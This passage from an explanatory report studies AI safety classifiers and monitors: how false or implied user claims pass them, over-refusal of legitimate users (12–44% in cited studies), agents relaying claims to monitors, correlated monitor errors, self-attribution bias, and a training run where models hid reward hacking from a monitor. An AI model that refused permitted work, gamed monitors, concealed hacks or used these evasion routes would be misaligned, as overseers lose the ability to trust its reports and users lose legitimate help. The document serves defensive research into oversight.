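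A user can also get past a classifier without claiming any role or purpose, so a classifier that ignores such claims would still be vulnerable. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests, stating the aim bluntly in some versions and only implying it in others. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the requests when the aim was blunt and 340 when it was implied, and most of the additional answers were harmful. The classifiers also caught fewer requests when the aim was implied. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones.

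### True claims that models refuse

Developers can make models suspicious of claims, but the models then refuse some honest users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, yet the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware.

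Telling the models about the competition, or about being on the defending team, didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that contained such a statement and 11.6% of the rest. The students may have added these statements more often when a request sounded dangerous, which could explain the difference even if the statements had no effect. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and tried the prompts again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements caused refusals, although some of the drop could be chance if a refused prompt sometimes succeeds on a second attempt. The models date from 2024, so current refusal rates may differ.

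In Bayesian terms, these models acted as if attackers claim authorization more often than defenders do. That may be true of the jailbreaks in their training data, but it was false in the competition, where everyone was a defender. How much weight a claim deserves depends on who uses the system, so a classifier tuned on one group of users can be wrong about another.

Researchers run into similar refusals. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, often because the survivors' descriptions were graphic, even though the prompts identified the users as researchers. In Gringras's cases, by contrast, patients who truthfully described themselves as patients got less information than a doctor would have, which gives other patients a reason to lie about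 their role.

Figures for novelists are harder to find. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied how people use chatbots to write stories. When a model refused a prompt on a sensitive subject, the next prompt was essentially the same in 17% of cases, compared with 8% when the model had answered. For the average user, about 36% of these repeated prompts got past the refusal. This shows that some refusals are inconsistent, but not how many users were serious writers or how many refusals were mistakes.

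Recorded permission works better than claimed permission, but models can still refuse authorized people. *SudoBench* (2026) gave ten models pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. Without information about authorization, the two requests looked identical, and the models handled both correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. On tasks where the right answer depended on who had written an instruction, recording its source raised the share of correct pairs from 6.2% to 49.6%. In 27% of the remaining failures, the model refused because the resource was sensitive, such as personnel data, without citing any problem with the permission.

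### Judging the answer instead of the stated purpose

OpenAI responded by making the user's purpose matter less. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be preparing a celebration or building a bomb. The paper shows that an older model, o3, fully answered a technical question of this kind but refused when a request for the same information was worded in a way that sounded more malicious.

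Under the newer method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, a model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A grader then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, and the model's reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

If a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, its reward is 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, so training favors it. The safety score depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which usually doesn't depend on whether the user is a technician. But the graders read the user's prompt as well as the answer, so a false claim could still influence the scores.

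The policy still uses a user's stated purpose, but only to make the model stricter. If somebody says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others. This is much like a rule that lets an agent's declaration narrow its permissions but never widen them.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. The version trained with the new method gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on others. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the older version's. The reviewers found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older version's in 30%.

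GPT-5's mistakes also seem less serious. In a test using prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of this. The team also didn't compare prompts with and without claims of role or purpose, so the results don't show how much harder the model became to persuade with a false claim.

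This approach gives legitimate experts the same general answer as everyone else, which is why OpenAI also runs verified-access programs. A simpler option is to tell a model to assess each request before it responds. When Meguimtsop and Acuna did this, the refusal rate rose from 58% to 87% for requests for scientific misconduct and from 2% to 6% for legitimate requests.

Designers can similarly tell a classifier to ignore tone and framing and grade only the usable harmful content. When Zhou and colleagues placed a short refusal in front of harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts to "safe". With the narrower instruction, it changed 1.7%. The original instructions already included a warning about refusals followed by harmful details, so narrowing the task seems to have helped more than the warning.

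### How a user's claim differs from a model's declaration

Users' claims and models' declarations are both easy to make and often impossible to verify. Comparing the two is most useful for predicting how a classifier will respond to a sentence, since the same words can have the same effect whoever wrote them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the sentence about university course material was part of the reply, so Llama Guard 4 received it as the model's description of its own output.

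The comparison is much less useful for estimating how often declarations are false. The share of users who lie about being doctors depends on who the users are. A model's declaration may be an honest summary, and a false one can have several causes. The agent may be mistaken, as in the branch example, or may have copied the claim from its user. Training may also have taught it to add a reassuring phrase to risky answers because graders liked it, in which case the phrase would be more common in answers that deserve scrutiny.

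Users can also give permission. A model can't, so when an agent says that an action is permitted, it is always reporting somebody else's decision. If a user writes "delete those seven branches" and has authority over them, the sentence is itself the authorization, and there is no separate fact to verify. But writing "I am a doctor" doesn't make it true, and "my manager approved this" reports a decision by somebody else. A classifier that treats everything the user writes as authoritative will confuse permission with claims about the world, and one that distrusts all of it will block actions the user has the right to order.

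### When the model repeats the user's claim

A model can repeat a user's false claim to the classifier as its own description of what it is doing. Suppose a user wants to steal passwords and asks the model for an email that imitates a bank.

1. The user falsely says that the email is for a company's security training.
2. The model accepts this and writes the email under the heading "Example for security training".
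3. A classifier that reads only the output sees a document with a harmless label, apparently from a model that knows what it was asked to write.
4. The classifier applies a more lenient standard to the email.

The model hasn't tried to deceive anybody, so a monitor looking for dishonesty in its reasoning would find none.

The available evidence covers separate parts of this chain. Kanke's debate-coach requests show that a user's stated purpose can change how a model labels its reply, although the labels in that study were accurate. Zhou and colleagues show that a false label can change a classifier's verdict. A study would have to track the same false claims from prompt to verdict to measure how often they produce a false label that changes the verdict.

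Reading the user's prompt as well would show the classifier where the label came from, but the classifier could then mistakenly count the same claim twice. Suppose 10% of requests of a certain kind are harmful, and honest users claim a professional role twice as often as dishonest ones. The claim lowers the probability of harm from 10% to 5.3%. If the model would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, the repetition adds no information. A classifier that treats it as independent confirmation would lower the probability again, to 2.7%.

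When agents pass a claim to one another, its source can get lost. Hu passed requests through a summarizer and a memory component before a monitor judged them. The original notes marked the authorization as reported by a requester and unverified. The two components often shortened this to a statement that the action was authorized. Three monitors approved between 0% and 5% of the risky requests with the original marking, and between 57% and 81% after the notes had passed through the two components.

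The marking hadn't made the monitors good at telling safe requests from risky ones. With it, they also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests, and after it disappeared they refused none. A better summarizer preserved the marking's wording 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. When Hu also told monitors not to accept unverified authorization, some remained vulnerable and others began to reject legitimate requests.

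A model can also make a user's claim look like a verified fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), four commercial assistants and Llama 3.2 all rejected a user's bare claim to be their developer. The user then asked the model to test the claim with its own questions. A model that accepted the claim this way then described its hidden settings and the cloud servers it supposedly ran on, although it was running on a Windows computer. A classifier reading that transcript would find a statement that the user had passed a check, but the check relied only on the user's answers.

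Claude Code removes the model's messages, which keeps the repeated claim from the classifier, but the original claim remains in the user's message. Removal may not be possible for documents, because the heading on the email is part of the output. The classifier can instead judge what the email would do if somebody sent it. For actions, Hu recommends that software store the source and status of each authorization as structured data attached to the claim, so that a summarizer can't drop them. If a user says the team lead approved deleting the branches, the record would show that the user reported this and that nobody has confirmed it, even if the agent later repeats the claim confidently.

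## Whether a separate classifier is independent of the model it checks

A model that repeats a user's claim adds no evidence, and a second check on an agent's actions adds just as little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Running the classifier as a separate program doesn't rule this out. A classifier is independent only to the degree that its errors are unconnected with the agent's errors and statements. That depends on three things:

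- Information. The classifier doesn't read the model's account of its own actions.
- Model. The classifier has different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and preferably different training data and a different developer.
- Training. The classifier's verdicts don't affect what the monitored model learns to do or say.

A design can have one of these without the others. In the branch example, suppose the classifier is a copy of the agent's model that reads only the request and the command. The agent's remark that the branches are its own can't influence the verdict. But if the model tends to read "old branches" as including those on the server, the agent and the classifier will both make that mistake.

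A classifier from another company may not share the tendency, but it can still accept a false claim of ownership if it reads the remark. Even if the classifier doesn't read the remark, the agent's developer can undermine it by rewarding the agent for getting commands approved. The agent may then learn to delete branches through a script that the classifier doesn't recognize as dangerous.

### How the errors of two checks combine

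Suppose checks A and B each miss 10% of unauthorized actions, and an action goes ahead only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

Suppose A and B each miss 10% of unauthorized actions. If their errors are independent, 1% of unauthorized actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, B adds nothing and 10% get through. In between, the share that gets through is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.25, 3.25% get through, more than three times the share under independence.

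Two checks can make correlated errors even if neither influences the other. Suppose one unauthorized action in ten is hard to judge, and each check misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% overall, but about 30% of the hard actions get past both, so the joint miss rate is the same 3.25%.

Independence also increases false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless actions and either can block an action, together they block 9.75% of harmless actions when their errors are independent, but only 5% when they wrongly flag the same actions.

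An agent's own judgment is in effect the first check on its actions, so a classifier's miss rate on that agent's mistakes matters more than its general miss rate. If an agent proposes an unauthorized action in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, a classifier that misses 10% of those actions lets two through. A classifier that shares enough of the agent's misunderstandings to miss half the unauthorized actions lets ten through, even if it misses only 10% on a test set from other sources.

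### Programs that failed together

Software engineers used this arithmetic long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

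Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

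Students at different universities had made the same mistakes, and about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by calculating the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson didn't think unclear instructions had caused the shared faults. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately go wrong in the same places.

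The experiment covered one small programming problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that extra versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as programmers and found that combining versions still improved reliability on average.

Testing can't easily confirm independence either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Classifiers face a milder version of the problem because real violations are scarce. Anthropic had 52 real overeager actions for testing auto mode. If two classifiers never missed the same action in a set of that size, the true rate at which both miss could still be as high as 5.6% (the upper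 end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Two independent classifiers that each miss 10% of violations would both miss 1%, and 52 cases are far too few to confirm a rate that low.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

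Choosing a model from another developer helped only a little. Having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and about 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

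Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. By a standard formula, *n* votes with average correlation *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, so an average correlation of just under 0.4 is enough to reduce nine votes to 2.2.

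However, on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote can't use a correct answer that only a minority of models give, but a safety system could catch some of what most classifiers miss by blocking an action whenever any classifier flags it. It would then also block every action that any classifier flagged by mistake.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't translate directly into a joint miss rate. A classifier can be wrong about an unauthorized action in only one way, by allowing it, so two classifiers that both err always agree. The important question is how often they err on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that covers both situations. For yes-or-no decisions it is

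*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their errors were independent. Independent errors give 0, and identical errors give 1. For the two checks with a joint miss rate of 3.25%, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is 0.865 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.82, so *κ* is 0.25, the same as the correlation.

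Goel and colleagues calculated this measure for 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models had more similar errors. If the trend holds for safety verdicts, then as models improve, a check by another company's model will add less than its accuracy suggests. But the evidence comes from exam questions and older models, and classifiers that judge an agent's commands may behave differently.

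### Judges that favor similar models and their own actions

A judge that shares another model's mistakes will also accept them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%) when the same questions were multiple-choice. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation remained after the team controlled for accuracy, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

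A model can also be lenient toward an action because it has just taken it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In the baseline, a model judged an action shown in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated its action in the same reply as the action or in a follow-up, so the conversation implied that the action was its own.

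The team checked GPT-5's ratings of code by running software tests. They measured how often a working piece of code got a higher rating than a faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up and 0.89 in the same reply. It mainly overrated faulty code. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

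Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason more didn't consistently help. The bias was strongest when a model judged output it had actually produced. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's code in every format, so a developer who tests a monitor only on other models' actions can miss the bias.

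Judging the action in a new conversation largely avoids this bias. Both auto mode and Codex's Auto-review use a separate reviewer. Confessions are more prone to the bias because the model assesses an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in long agent sessions.

A model that reviews its own work in a new conversation is no longer bound by its earlier commitment, but it has the same weights and tends to interpret things the same way. Deployed reviewers often come from the same developer as the agent, as they do in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't read the agent's messages, so its information is more independent, but it may still misread a request in the same way as the agent. Codex's reviewer has the same weakness and also reads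 the agent's updates.

Auto mode's classifier missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data leaks, which is consistent with this concern. However, the two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't measure shared errors.

### Verdicts that shape what the agent learns to say

A classifier can lose its independence as the agent trains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

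If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Baker and colleagues found the same pattern when they deliberately trained a model against a monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

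A classifier that reads declarations could create the same pressure if its verdicts affect the agent's rewards. Suppose it blocks 90% of unauthorized actions that come with a candid explanation and 30% of those with a bland one. Actions with bland explanations get through seven times as often (70% against 10%). Suppose also that only approved actions earn a reward, and that after each training round the agent uses each kind of explanation in proportion to how often that kind was rewarded.

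| Stage of training | Unauthorized actions with a bland explanation | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 84% |
| After one round | 44% | 64% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 39% |

Real training is slower and less tidy, but the trend doesn't depend on these numbers. The classifier hasn't changed, but it blocks fewer actions, so the developer could mistakenly conclude that the model is behaving better.

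Hiding the agent's declarations from the classifier removes the reward for better explanations, but the agent can still earn rewards by finding commands whose effects the classifier fails to recognize. Even without these rewards, a developer who tests several versions of an agent and releases the one blocked least often may be selecting the version that is best at getting approval.

### When dependence helps

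A classifier can't judge work it doesn't understand, and the models that understand an agent's work best are often those most like the agent. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognize a correct answer to a question it would get wrong. Goel and colleagues found that more capable judges' scores followed true accuracy more closely. Howe and Carroll found that a more capable monitor resisted nearly all the rationalizations that had misled a small one.

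A developer who insists on an unrelated model may have to accept a much weaker one. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared relatively inexpensive models as monitors and found miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Suppose a developer's own best model misses 20% of its agent's mistakes, partly because the model and the agent are related, while an unrelated model misses 30%. If the developer can afford only one, the related model is the better choice. If the developer uses both and their misses are independent, 6% of the mistakes get past both models.

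A weaker model can contribute because it sometimes gets right what a stronger one gets wrong. Goel and colleagues also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models improved more on tasks where the weak and strong models had made less similar mistakes.

Probes of a model's internal activity are an extreme case of useful dependence. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on examples already labelled harmful or harmless and record a list of activations, *h*, for each. They then choose a weight for each number, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that

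*s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues begins with a probe of this kind.

A probe is not independent of the model it checks, because it measures that model's activations. But it doesn't have to rely on what the model says, and it may detect something the model computes but doesn't write down. In the branch example, an agent might write "these branches are my own" both when the log in its context confirms this and when it is only guessing. If its activations differ between the two cases, a probe could tell them apart even though the sentences are identical.

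A probe on the agent's activations doesn't help with a sincere mistake when the activations show no sign of doubt. If the agent has misread the log and is sure that it created the branches, its activations may look the same as when it is right. The activations also reflect the text the agent is writing, so a persuasive explanation might still affect the probe's score. If developers train the agent to get low scores from the probe, it may learn to produce different activations while still deleting the wrong branches.

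### What each kind of independence costs

Users face some extra blocks and questions when the classifier's information is independent of the agent. A separate monitor that reads the agent's messages for admissions requires another model call.

Using a different model as the classifier can reduce accuracy, as the range of miss rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench* suggests. If another company runs the classifier, that company has to receive the user's code and commands, which some customers won't allow. It usually can't use probes either, because they require access to the activations of the model being checked. A designer who accepts these drawbacks may still get only a modest reduction in shared errors.

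When a rule can be stated exactly, ordinary code can provide an independent check using fewer resources than a second model. A program that looks up who created a branch doesn't share a language model's habits of interpretation, although its programmer may have made a mistake.

A developer who keeps a classifier out of an agent's training gives up a useful signal, because the classifier's verdicts could teach the agent to stop proposing unauthorized actions. A compromise is to train with one classifier and keep a second out of training. If the first blocks fewer actions over time while the second flags as many as before, the agent has probably learned to get past the first classifier rather than to behave better. This requires the developer to build and maintain two classifiers that make different errors. The developer also has to limit how often the second classifier's results influence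 changes to the agent, since each such change makes that classifier a little more like part of the training.
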